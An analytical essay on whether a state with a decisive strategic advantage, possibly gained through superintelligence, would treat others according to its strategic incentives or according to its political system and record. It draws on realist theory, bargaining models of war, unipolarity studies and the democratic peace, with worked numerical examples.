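# How states with a decisive strategic advantage treat others: incentives, political system and past record

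## The claim and how it can be tested

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over every rival, in technology and in other respects, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and his definition is quoted here from Mateusz, an author at the research group Convergence Analysis. No state has such a lead today. Much of the current interest in the idea comes from people who think the first state to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) might acquire one. ASI means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters strategically.

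How a state with a decisive strategic advantage would treat others matters long before any state has one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that states have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain such an advantage. A government has a reason to fight while it still can if it expects to lose its independence, but not if it expects to be left alone.

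The claim is that a state able to overpower all others would act on its strategic incentives, meaning the gains, losses and dangers that its position creates, and that its political system and history are of little help in predicting its behaviour. People who try to make such predictions usually rely on one of those two. Many in the AI debate assume that a democracy would use supremacy more gently than a dictatorship. The essay *China Derangement Syndrome* argues from the historical record that China has shown little interest in overthrowing distant governments.

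### A strong and a weak form

In its strong form the claim is that regime type and past record make no difference. Regime type here means above all whether rulers answer to voters, courts and a legislature. Someone who already knows a state's position would learn nothing more about its future conduct by studying its institutions or its history. In the notation of probability:

P(conduct | position, regime, record) = P(conduct | position)

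The weak form allows that regime and record matter, but holds that position matters more. If the strong form is right, a small country should fear a democratic hegemon as much as an autocratic one. If only the weak form is right, the country has reason to prefer one to the other, though it should still worry most about how large the lead becomes. One well-established difference in how regimes in the same position treat others would refute the strong form. The weak form fails only if that difference is at least as large as the difference that a change in a state's power makes.

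Few writers state the strong form of the claim outright. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* comes close. It claims that a single factor, access to AI capabilities, "overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes", and that even an ally of the winner would have no recourse if the winner breached its sovereignty. This concerns what a dominant state could do to others and leaves open what it would choose to do. The addendum to *China Derangement Syndrome* comes closer. Its author considers the possibility that countries turn aggressive once they become rich and militarily powerful, however passive they seemed before, but admits not knowing how to evaluate it.

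### How large a lead

A state's incentives depend on the size of its lead, which can be divided into three levels. A state with a regional lead far outmatches its neighbours but still faces distant equals that can punish it or arm its victims. A state with a larger lead could defeat anyone, but with heavy losses. Mateusz imagines a United States certain of eventual victory in a war against the whole BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, but only after sizable losses. A state with an extreme lead could defeat anyone with almost no losses.

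Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes between a *decisive* and an *overwhelming* advantage. A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to get what it wants from any adversary. If its advantage is overwhelming, it also suffers only negligible losses in the process. The difference can be large. In Delaney's example, a confrontation with China might divert resources from a fast-growing American economy and forfeit the gains from trade, and any surviving Chinese nuclear weapons would put American cities at risk. Mateusz uses the words differently and would not call a victory with serious losses decisive. Delaney's usage is better suited to testing the claim, because it separates how certain a state is to win from how much it would lose in doing so.

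*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws the line at nuclear deterrence instead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue adversaries widely, but nuclear deterrence still holds. If a state has a "strategic monopoly", deterrence is gone and its rivals' fate depends on its will. Subnuclear dominance is more than a regional lead but less than what Bostrom described, because a nuclear-armed rival could still protect its independence.

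A growing lead makes it easier for a state to take things from others, but it also makes others less dangerous to that state, so a bigger lead does not always mean a stronger incentive to dominate. A regional power may crush a neighbour because a distant rival could use that neighbour as a base. A state with an overwhelming advantage doesn't have that worry, but it could crush the neighbour without losing anything. Predicting conduct from incentives therefore requires saying which effect is stronger in a given situation.

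A state may also never gain an overwhelming advantage. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that adversaries in war adapt, which limits the easy victories available to "even a perfect intelligence". Mateusz points to the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much stronger than its opponents but failed to install or keep the government it wanted.

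### The behaviour to be explained

"Treatment of others" covers very different acts, and a state may commit one without the others. Conquest means taking territory and ruling it. Regime change replaces a foreign government but leaves the country formally independent. Forced disarmament removes the means of resistance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a version in which the holder of ASI forcibly stops every other AI programme. Extraction means taking wealth, labour or resources, either as tribute or through dictated terms of trade. Mass killing is also included, but the argument from incentives looks weaker for it than for disarmament, because killing a people who can no longer resist adds little to the victor's safety.

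Broad labels can hide these differences, so two people who agree that a dominant America would "disempower" China may expect quite different things. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "trampling" to mean undermining a country's survival. Delaney counts China as nearly disempowered if the Communist Party falls from power, or if the country merely ceases to be a great power, which could happen without an invasion.

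Restraint means leaving others their independence, territory or resources when a state could take them. It is harder to observe than conquest, since a state may hold back simply because there is nothing worth taking. North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, is home to between tens and hundreds of people with stone-age technology, who have violently repelled attempts at contact. Mateusz offers the island as evidence that even an enormous technological gap does not let one side impose its will in a morally acceptable way. But Mateusz concedes that industrialised countries have nothing to gain there, so it is unclear whether they hold back out of principle or indifference.

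A state can also bind itself by treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China could each promise, before either had won the race to superintelligence, to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, because the expected share is the same but the guarantee carries no risk. Once one side has won, it holds everything, and keeping the promise means giving part of it away. If incentives decide, states will sign such treaties beforehand and break them afterwards. Signing is therefore not evidence of restraint, since a state acting only on incentives would sign too. Keeping the treaty after winning would be evidence, unless the state had made the treaty impossible to break. Forethought, a research organisation,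 proposes doing this by building a superintelligence that refuses to crush weaker countries.

### Three tests

If a state's power determines how it treats others, its behaviour should change when its power changes. One way to test this is to compare a state with its earlier self, since much about the country stays the same while its lead grows or shrinks. But other things can change along with power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that an ASI strong enough to give a state an advantage abroad would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks and balances could survive. The state's political system would then change at the same time as its international position, and a before-and-after comparison could not separate their effects.

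Patell and Guest distinguish two ways in which a state's rise to dominance can make its earlier conduct a poor guide to its later conduct. In a "power shift", the state's goals stay the same, but what it stands to gain or lose changes. In a "type shift", the goals change, because new people take office or because those already in office grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. The two can look identical from outside. Only a power shift supports the claim about incentives. In a type shift, political institutions could matter a great deal, because they help determine who takes office and how easily others can remove them.

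Different regimes should also act alike in the same position. Testing this requires pairs of states with a similar lead, a similar prize, and similar danger from outside, which history seldom provides. A clear difference between a well-matched democracy and autocracy would refute the strong form, but similar behavior in a handful of pairs would not prove it, since small samples can miss real differences.

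Finally, a state's conduct before dominance should predict little about its conduct afterwards, because weak states have few opportunities to misbehave. One commenter on *China Derangement Syndrome* cited the maxim "Hide your strength, bide your time" and concluded that if a country's leaders are clever enough, its peaceful behaviour below some threshold of capability is no evidence of how it will behave above it. Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion from signalling theory. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war while it is rising, so it will make the same early sacrifices to look harmless.

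As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks a rising state is equally likely to be restrained or aggressive. Suppose also that, while weak, a restrained state keeps the peace 95% of the time and an aggressive one 90%. A peaceful record then raises the probability that the state is restrained only from 50% to about 51% (0.95 ÷ 1.85). Now suppose the state once had a chance to seize something valuable at little risk, and that 80% of restrained states would have held back but only 20% of aggressive ones. Holding back then raises the probability from 50% to 80%. A fair test of the past record therefore has to use such occasions and account for the state's capabilities at the time.

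Patell and Guest also cite research which found that a reputation for restraint makes a state's reassurances more credible. That finding concerns what rivals believe, but the question here is whether they are right to believe it.

Comparisons over time can produce mixed results. Every state might grow more aggressive as it gains power, while their ranking by aggressiveness stays the same. Both power and the past record would then matter. The strong form of the claim would be false, but the weak form might still be true.

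### Incentives that fit any outcome

A claim about incentives predicts an outcome only if someone weighs the incentives before the event. Delaney gives reasons why a dominant America might leave China alone: an attack would sacrifice trade, divert resources and still carry some nuclear risk. Delaney adds in a note that China, though unable to challenge the United States at first, might catch up later, so Washington might at least partly disempower it in advance. A defender of the claim could therefore cite the future threat if America attacked, or the lost trade if it held back.

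The comments on *China Derangement Syndrome* contain a small example of how the meaning of "incentives" can be stretched. One participant argued that geopolitical interest predicts the conduct of superpowers better than their national character or stated motives do. Another replied that internal politics matter too, since Vladimir Putin gained approval and power at home by invading Ukraine. The first participant agreed at once and went on defending a model based on "incentive structures". By then the term included a ruler's domestic rewards, which are how a political system would affect the ruler's conduct, so evidence that political systems matter could no longer count against the strong claim.

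Two rules guard against this. First, the incentives have to come from the state's position among other states, so a leader's fear of voters or generals counts as an effect of regime type. Second, whoever makes the prediction has to fix it before looking at how the state behaved. That includes specifying what the state stood to gain, what it would have had to give up, what it had to fear, which behaviour should follow, and what result would count as a failure. For historical cases, where the outcome is already known, the prediction has to rely on what decision-makers could have known at the time.

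Even a well-specified prediction may be coarse. According to a summary of Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the international environment may shape the general outline of a state's policy but not its specific responses. If so, incentives could explain why a strong state dominates its neighbours but not why it conquers one and only taxes another.

### Evidence by analogy

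No state has yet held a worldwide decisive advantage, so all the evidence comes from cases that resemble one in some respects: empires, regional powers, the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, and experiments with people or machines. People disagree about which cases come close. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. The group also disagreed about whether America's first atomic bombs could have given it control of the world.

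The technology may also differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. The studies it covers still find the nuclear experience a compelling precedent for the strategic problem.

Past dominant states also had to worry that rivals would recover and retaliate, which a state with a decisive advantage might not. Patell and Guest observe that states normally hold one another to account through repeated dealings, and that the holder of a decisive advantage might outgrow the system in which this happens. Rendall and colleagues describe the same change as a move from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. All the historical evidence comes from anarchy, so it could mislead in either direction. It makes a future dominant state look safer than it would be where past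 powers held back for fear of later punishment, and more dangerous where they attacked for fear of later rivals.

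## Why a dominant state's incentives might decide its behaviour

The claim that a state's position decides how it behaves rests mostly on structural realism, or neorealism, Kenneth Waltz's 1979 theory of world politics. Older realists had looked for the causes of war partly in human nature. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) recalls that Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, traced conflict to the desire for scarce goods and the desire for power, but tended to emphasise the second. Waltz instead looked for the cause in the conditions under which states deal with one another.

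### Why states in like positions should act alike

According to a summary by H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, Waltz's theory starts from whether the system is ordered by anarchy or hierarchy and how its members differ. States live in anarchy and have much the same jobs, such as defending themselves, collecting taxes and governing. They differ mainly in how much power they have. A government that neglects its defences cannot count on anyone to rescue it, so governments with very different ideas come under pressure to act in similar ways. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz grants that states are free to ignore these pressures but expects them to suffer for it.

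Waltz writes that "unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others." The American founders feared unchecked power at home, and he asks why it should be any safer between countries. He thinks the United States means well but defines peace and justice to its own liking. Its record in Central America shows little restraint where nobody could push back.

Waltz also holds that a profound change in a state's surroundings outweighs its habits. After the Second World War, the United States dropped its long tradition of avoiding lasting commitments abroad. Japan pressed for supremacy in Asia after it beat China in 1895, but behaved quite differently after its own defeat in 1945. The American example is better evidence, because Japan's political system changed along with its position when it received a new constitution under occupation. Waltz predicted that Japan would sooner or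 later overcome its aversion to nuclear weapons. Japan still has none, but this doesn't disprove his prediction because he gave no date.

Waltz says his theory describes the pressures on states and leaves their responses to other theories. His examples show how much those responses can differ under similar pressures. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 but, on Bismarck's advice, took no Austrian territory, and thirteen years later Austria-Hungary was available as an ally. In 1871 the Germans defeated France, took Alsace and most of Lorraine, and earned lasting hatred. Bismarck led the same rising power after both crushing victories, so knowing only that Prussia had won would not have been enough to predict both settlements.

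John Mearsheimer shares Waltz's starting point but expects more aggression. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the fullest statement of this "offensive realism", he argues that states can never be sure of each other's intentions, so their safest course is to gain as much power as possible and, ideally, to dominate their region. Waltz thinks too much power is self-defeating because it frightens other states into arming or joining forces. "Defensive realism" builds on that idea. *The Manhattan Trap* adopts defensive realism as a working assumption and describes states as acting mainly to prevent threats to their survival.

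The two men also disagree about what happens once a state is dominant. Waltz expects it to take on too many tasks abroad and wear itself out while others slowly catch up. He also says that a state without serious enemies has wide latitude in foreign policy, which leaves room for domestic politics to shape it. Mearsheimer expects a state that dominates its own region to defend the existing order and work hard to stop any other state from dominating a region elsewhere. He thought it practically impossible to dominate the whole world, because it is hard to move armies across oceans, unless one state acquired clear nuclear superiority. A decisive strategic advantage would be an exception of that kind, and in that case the two versions of realism imply different behaviour. A state that only wants to be safe could stop seeking power once nobody threatened it, while a state that treats more power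 as more safety would have no obvious point at which to stop.

### What a stronger state can demand

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Even a state that expects to gain more than it loses from a war would do better to get the same result without one, and so would its opponent. There should therefore be a settlement that both prefer to war. Neither the temptation to use force nor the lack of anything under anarchy to prevent it explains why states fail to reach that settlement.

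A simple version of the bargaining model shows how power shapes that settlement. Two states dispute a prize worth 1. The stronger one would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost it c, in units of the prize. War is therefore worth p − c to it, and it will not accept a smaller share in peace. The weaker state can keep at most the rest:

1 − (p − c) = 1 − p + c

If the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning and a war would cost it 0.15 of the prize, the weaker side can keep up to 0.55. If the chance of winning rises to 99% and the cost falls to 0.01, the weaker side can keep no more than 0.02. The table shows the two effects separately and adds a case with a high cost.

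| Stronger side's chance of winning (p) | Its cost of war (c) | Most the weaker side can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Most of the fall from 0.55 to 0.02 comes from the stronger side's better odds of winning. But once its victory is nearly certain, almost everything the weaker side can keep comes from the stronger side's reluctance to bear the losses of a war.

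These figures are upper limits on what the weaker state can keep. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works through the version in which the state facing the demand makes the offer and so keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If the stronger state dictates terms instead, the weaker one gets only what it could expect from fighting, which is practically nothing when it has a 1% chance of winning and would bear losses of its own.

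Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it would get more from a war than it already has. Suppose two states each hold half of a prize worth 1. If the stronger state has a 60% chance of winning a war and expects losses of 0.15, war is worth 0.45 to it. That is less than the half it already holds, so it has no reason to threaten war. If its chance of winning rises to 99% and its expected losses fall to 0.01, war is worth 0.98, and it can demand almost all of its neighbour's half, even if its government and goals are the same as before. Patell and Guest's "power shift" works in this way, and it is the best argument for treating a state's peaceful past as weak evidence of how it would behave once dominant.

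Peace is a poor sign of restraint by a dominant state because, as Waltz observes, powerful states often get peacefully what weaker states must fight for or go without. In his account, the United States landed 23,000 troops in the Dominican Republic within a week, and their presence alone made a war unnecessary. A count of wars would leave out that case, and it would leave out more cases like it as the dominant state's lead grows.

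The model is less useful for predicting whether a war will break out. Fearon finds that rational states can end up fighting mainly because they may hide or exaggerate their strength and determination to get a better deal, or because they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, replies that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If Gartzke is right, a good account of incentives could predict roughly what terms a weak country will have to accept, but not whether it will fight before accepting them.

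### Acting out of fear

A dominant state may also act to prevent a loss. Suppose there is some chance that a rival will one day inflict a loss L on it, and that acting now would lower that chance by q, at a cost k. Acting pays if

k < qL

If a state faces a possible loss of 100 from a rival, and attacking would cut the probability of that loss by five percentage points, the attack is worth 5. The state should attack if its losses from doing so would be 3, and hold back if they would be 20. A lead that reduces those losses can therefore change the decision even if the rival is no more threatening than before.

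The same lead may also make the rival less dangerous. If the state's loss from acting falls from 20 to 3, but the rival becomes so weak that acting lowers the risk by only two points, a benefit worth 2, the state would still lose more than it gained. Whether the loss or the danger falls faster depends on the weapons involved. A few surviving nuclear missiles could keep both high. If rivals can copy a technology in secret, the danger could stay high while the loss from stopping them falls.

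An action can also pass the test without being the best one available. If each point of risk reduction is worth 1, an invasion that lowers the risk by five points but brings losses of 3 has a net gain of 2. If inspections backed by threats lower the risk by four points and bring losses of only 1, their net gain is 3. A state moved only by fear should choose the inspections, so fear is a more convincing motive for forced disarmament than for conquest.

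Waltz describes the First World War as a preventive war on all sides. Germany feared Russia's rapid growth in industry and population, while Britain and France had the same fear of Germany. None of these countries was dominant, so the case shows how strong the motive for preventive war can be, but not that supremacy produces it.

### Why a temporary lead presses harder

Fearon's puzzle also applies to preventive war. A rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it could offer its rival concessions, now and in the future, until attacking was no longer worthwhile. Fearon argues that such wars come from a commitment problem, and that unequal growth alone would not cause them. Once the rising state is strong, it can break its promises, and no higher authority will stop it.

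Powell works out how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war will increase by Δ in the next round and stay there, and that war destroys a fraction d of the prize. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers to fight now whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting, and the right side is what fighting destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the rising state's chances have to improve by more than 25 percentage points before war is worthwhile for the declining state. If war would destroy only 2%, an improvement of just over two points is enough. A state that could win with almost no destruction would therefore have reason to strike at even slight signs that a rival was catching up.

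If the lead is permanent, Δ is zero and the condition never holds. The dominant state can negotiate again at any time with the same advantage, so it has no need to hurry. This suggests that a state sure of its lead would extract concessions by threat, while one that expects to lose its lead would destroy or disarm its rivals while it can. Weak countries have reason to fear both, but proposals to make a leading state feel more secure address only the second danger.

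Powell describes one way a lasting lead can still provoke a war. Keeping up the forces that deter an attack costs money every year, and the total may exceed the expected cost of a war to remove the threat. Suppose guarding against a rival costs 1 a year and the state values each year's costs at 95% of the previous year's. Guarding forever then costs 20 in today's terms, so a war expected to cost 15 looks cheaper. This motive requires a rival strong enough to need guarding against, so it fades as the lead becomes overwhelming.

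### Why others doubt promises of restraint

The commitment problem also works against a state that is about to become dominant. Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year and value each year at 90% of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. Today they are equally strong, and a war would destroy 30% of the stream's value. The state about to fall behind could expect 0.5 × 0.7 × 10, or 3.5, from fighting now, so its rising rival must offer at least that much to keep the peace.

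The rising state can offer its rival all of this year's benefit, worth 1, and promise a share of later years. But the rival won't believe a promise that would leave the rising state with less than it could later take by force. If the rising state's chance of winning will rise only to 60%, it could then expect 4.2 from a war, so it can credibly promise up to 5.8. That promise is worth 5.22 today, which brings the total offer to 6.22, more than enough to keep the rival from fighting. If the rising state is instead heading for near-total dominance and will be able to take 9.8, it can credibly promise only 0.2, worth 0.18 today. Its best credible offer is then 1.18, and the rival does better to fight.

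Both sides in this example know each other's strength fully and would prefer a settlement to war, but the size of the coming advantage makes a settlement impossible. A leader may sincerely intend to be generous, but in this calculation others cannot rely on that intention, because each expects the future leader to take whatever it can. Proposals to bind the winner of an AI race in advance are attempts to solve this problem.

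Powell rejects the idea that states go to war because a prize cannot be shared, which might seem a simpler explanation for a war over world supremacy. Suppose two states dispute a territory that they cannot divide, and one would win a war for it with probability 0.7. A lottery with the same odds would give each state the same chance of getting the territory without the losses of war, so both would expect to do better than by fighting. But the loser might refuse to hand over the territory, which is again a commitment problem.

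Some concessions make the problem worse because they weaken the side that makes them. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Giving up a defensible border makes further demands more likely. A weaker country that disarms in return for a guarantee of its independence makes the same kind of concession, because it gives up its means of punishing the other side for breaking the guarantee.

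Waltz is equally doubtful about institutions, arguing that powerful states create them and keep them only while doing so serves their interests. The Bretton Woods system, which governed exchange rates after the Second World War, lasted until the United States decided in 1971 that it no longer benefited. The political scientist Stephen Krasner found, in examples from 350 years, that strong states had applied the rules selectively, to the weak. Waltz concedes that states obey most international law most of the time. His evidence therefore suggests that a dominant state would keep its promises on many ordinary matters but break them when they became burdensome.

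Distrust can be dangerous even if it is mistaken. Immanuel Kant, whom Waltz quotes, thought that in a world without law a much stronger neighbour injured a weaker country merely by being stronger, and that this could justify an attack. *The Manhattan Trap* applies similar reasoning to a state on the verge of building ASI. Its rivals might judge that a limited attack, by cyber operations or conventional weapons, was less risky than letting the project finish. The paper allows for exceptions if the rivals do not understand what the project means, do not know about it, or expect to win the race themselves. Rivals could therefore attack a leader who would have left them alone, because they could not know the leader's intentions, and the attack would give the leader a reason to disarm them.

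### Reasons a dominant state might hold back

The calculations so far treat a state as a single actor that always takes the better deal. In the chapter *Decisive Strategic Advantage* of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists reasons why a human organisation might not behave this way. He asks when the holder of such an advantage would use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making body able to solve all major global coordination problems. A singleton could be a tyranny, a democracy or a set of enforceable rules, so forming one is a broader act than conquest.

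A dominant state may hold back because its ambition is limited. Most people and governments value each additional gain less than the one before. Bostrom's example is that a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of making it ten times larger, although the expected amount of territory is the same. One participant in Katja Grace's reading group applied this to the American atomic monopoly, arguing that the United States would probably have refused an even bet between world hegemony and destruction. If a state had nothing to lose because success was certain, this caution would not restrain it, and it would need a different reason to refrain, such as having no use for more territory.

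People also follow rules that do not maximise their gain. They may settle for what is good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or act according to a role they believe in. A government that sees itself as a liberator might find it hard to annex the country it has freed. Bostrom notes that human decision-makers often seem to act this way, but he does not estimate how often they keep to such rules when breaking them would bring a large gain.

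Uncertainty holds people back too. Revolutions often fail to bring about what their leaders promised, even when they overthrow the old order. Someone considering an irreversible, unprecedented step that breaks established norms has good reason to hesitate. This restraint would weaken if the dominant state could forecast the results much better.

Bostrom argues that coordinating a seizure of power can be difficult because the participants could later turn on one another. Suppose sixty members of a group of one hundred can seize power and disenfranchise the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five to the remaining fifteen. Everyone who joins the first seizure risks becoming a victim of the next, and so has a reason to defend the existing rules. The argument applies better to a seizure of power within a country than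 to the domination of foreigners. Sixty officials who agree to subdue another state do not threaten one another by doing so, unless it requires powers that they could also use at home.

Finally, a dominant state may be more tempted to attack if conquest would do less harm. Bostrom thinks that conquering the world by nuclear war would have caused almost unthinkable moral, economic, political and human harm, even when only one country had the bomb. In his view, a first strike would be far more tempting to a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without killing or injuring anyone and with almost no damage. With a still greater lead, a country might persuade foreign populations to lay down their arms voluntarily. If it did so to replace national rivalry with fair and representative world government, Bostrom is not sure there would be a convincing moral objection.

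He concludes that a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to use that advantage. For a human government, that conclusion rests mainly on cost and uncertainty, the two restraints that better technology would clearly weaken. A larger lead does not remove limited ambitions or moral rules, because these belong to the people in charge. The list therefore only partly supports the claim that a state's position decides its behaviour.

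### Where the holder's values enter

In the bargaining model, a state's demands depend on how much it wants the prize, because the model measures its war losses (c) as a share of the prize's value to that state. For example, two states might each have a 99% chance of winning a war over territory and face losses that they value at 10. If one values the territory at 100, its c is 0.1, and the weaker side can keep at most 11% of the territory. If the other values the territory at 20, its c is 0.5, and the weaker side can keep up to 51%.

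The preventive calculation depends even more on judgement. The loss L might be the destruction of the country or the loss of first place in the world. A government that could accept being one great power among several would put the second loss at far less than 100. The cost k includes foreign deaths only if the government cares about them. With the earlier figures, a government that counted only its own costs, at 3, would attack, but one that added 17 for the harm to others would not.

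A state's behaviour also depends on who bears the costs of war. Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor, but he thinks it very important in practice that leaders may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. If a war would cost the country 0.15 and its ruler feels only a third of that, c falls to 0.05. If the dominant state has a 60% chance of winning, the most the weaker side can keep then drops from 0.55 to 0.45. Powell describes a related case in which factions within a country cannot commit to a division of wealth and power at home, which leads to a war abroad that a united state would not have fought.

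A structural realist can answer that competition narrows these differences. Governments that care little about power lose it, so the states that rise to the top will tend to value it. This argument is reasonable as an explanation of how a state becomes dominant, but weaker as an explanation of what it does next, because a state that nobody can punish can act on unusual preferences, whether generous or cruel.

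The diplomacy of the 1930s shows how much can depend on goals that others cannot infer from a state's position. In 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in an eastward expansion, but was not necessarily so. Powell notes that Britain kept making concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain. The usual theory that missing information causes war would predict the reverse. Germany was not a dominant state, and its growing strength worried the British whatever its aims were. But they could follow German rearmament and still not know whether a settlement was possible, because that depended on how much would satisfy Hitler.

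## Why political system and past record might still matter

Structural realism explains what a state does largely by the pressure that other states put on it. If no outside power can constrain a state, its domestic politics explain more of what it does. Waltz accepted this, writing that without counterweights "a country's internal impulses prevail", whether liberal or not. During the genocidal war that followed Yugoslavia's collapse, for example, the United States held back until Senator Robert Dole moved to make Bosnia an issue in the coming presidential election. Waltz attributes the intervention to political pressure at home and national ambition, because American security was not at stake.

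### Dominance without a rival

The United States since the Soviet collapse is the main test case. In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) describe a unipolar world as one in which a single state's capabilities put it in a class by itself. In 2006 the United States accounted for 46% of the world's military spending. Its lead still fell short of a decisive strategic advantage, because nuclear weapons protected its strongest rivals.

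In *Unipolarity: A Structural Perspective*, Jervis (2008) reasons from the dominant state's position that it may try to expand further instead of preserving the existing system. In the book version of *Unipolarity* (2012), he asks how the world would work if the dominant state were Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union or the United States of another era. He expects major differences, so he would reject the strong claim that position alone determines how a dominant state behaves. But he also thinks a dominant state would be hard to restrain, however benign its intentions or regime. Both are judgements about an imagined case, since none of those other states has held America's position.

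Jervis gives several reasons, summarised by Ikenberry and colleagues, why a leading state may not be satisfied with the world as it is, though most scholars had assumed it would be. Nobody stands in its way, its interests and fears grow with its power, and people worry more about the future when they have more to lose. *The Remaking of a Unipolar World* (Jervis 2006) illustrates the growth of fear with Rome and Britain. Rome had no equals but never established stable frontiers. Britain expanded beyond its trading posts in Africa and Asia partly because it could not keep order around them. Each new frontier brought new neighbours who might cause trouble, so defeating every rival may not make a state feel safe.

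American conduct shows that the same position can produce different policies. In Jervis's account, the first President Bush and Bill Clinton mostly used American power to preserve the existing system. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States embraced preventive war and aimed to turn other states into democracies. Neither its lead over others nor its constitution had changed much, so neither can explain the shift alone. Jervis also cites the attacks, American political culture, and George W. Bush's personality and religious convictions. The case therefore counts against the strong claim that position alone determines policy, but it is better evidence that leaders matter than that regime type does.

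Snyder, Shapiro and Bloch-Elkon (2011), in *Free hand abroad, divide and rule at home*, argue that a state with disproportionate power may try to remake the world or to shut out its troubles, so "because it could" is too glib an explanation for America's invasion of Iraq. The choice depends on how the state's leaders interpret threats and opportunities, which is shaped by ideology and domestic politics.

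Legro (2011), in *Sell Unipolarity?*, adds that America's position alone would lead us to expect it to be expansionist, but that it expanded only modestly for a state with such advantages. He also points out that studies of unipolarity often fail to compare its influence with that of other causes. Until someone makes that comparison, we cannot tell from the American case whether position matters more than political system and past record.

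A structural realist can answer that more freedom also brings more temptation. Suppose three states could each seize a foreign resource. One values it at 80, another values it at 30, and the third has no use for it or refuses on principle to take it. The table shows what each would do as the cost of seizing it falls.

| Cost of seizure | State that values it at 80 | State that values it at 30 | State that does not want it or refuses to take it |
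|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |
| 50 | Seizes it | Holds back | Holds back |
| 10 | Seizes it | Seizes it | Holds back |

If taking the resource costs 50, a state's decision depends on how much it wants the resource, but if the cost is only 10, even a mild interest is enough. With an overwhelming lead, domestic politics would therefore matter mainly if some governments had no wish to dominate or refused to do so on principle. Smaller ambitions or greater caution would protect other states much less.

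### The democratic peace when war is cheap

The best-known argument that regime type matters comes from the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other. *Does Democracy Cause Peace* (Ray 1998) separates this from the claim that democracies are less warlike in general. A weak country that is not a democracy would gain protection only if the broader claim is true. Statistical studies have tested both claims, but a pattern among ordinary states might not extend to a dominant one, depending on what causes the pattern.

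Michael Doyle asked in *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (1983) what difference liberal principles and institutions make to a state's foreign policy. *Liberal internationalism*, his essay for the Nobel Prize website, restates his answer that liberal states have made a separate peace among themselves, as Kant predicted, but are also prone to make war. He thinks that in their dealings with weak nonliberal states, they gave in to imperial interventions that they could neither sustain nor profit from.

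In 1993 Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett contrasted two explanations of the peace between democracies. The normative explanation is that democracies settle disputes at home by law and compromise, and treat other states the same way if they expect the same in return. The structural explanation is that institutions constrain leaders and the public is reluctant to bear the losses and expense of war. A war with few losses and little expense affects norms, institutional constraints and public reluctance differently.

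Norms could survive even when a state has little to lose from war, since people who think it wrong to attack a fellow democracy have no less reason to think so when victory is easy. A democracy that compromises on principle likewise has as much reason to do so with a weak country as with a strong one. But one that compromises only because it expects compromise in return has little reason to do so with a country that can neither help nor harm it.

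The dominant state also decides who counts as a democracy. According to a senior official quoted by Waltz, the Reagan administration debated the matter and concluded that the United States had no right to subvert a democracy but did have a right to act against an undemocratic government. Jervis notes that American presidents have also attacked democratic governments whose policies they found unacceptable, such as Venezuela's under Hugo Chávez and the Palestinian government under Hamas.

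The same norms can even give a democracy a reason to attack. If its leaders believe that only democracies make safe neighbours, they will see every other regime as a threat, whatever that regime does. Jervis describes the United States after 2001 as a state that had to threaten the security of nondemocracies to feel secure, and whose dominance made doing so look possible. Shared norms might therefore make a dominant democracy gentler than an autocracy towards some weak states and more dangerous to others.

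Institutional checks also offer protection, because a leader who needs the legislature's consent and has to defend the decision in public takes longer to start a war. The delay gives negotiators time and opponents of the war a chance to find mistakes. But a government may be able to win a very short war before the legislature can act, and legislators have less reason to resist a war that requires little sacrifice from their voters. Legislators can also push a reluctant government to use force, as Senator Bob Dole did over Bosnia.

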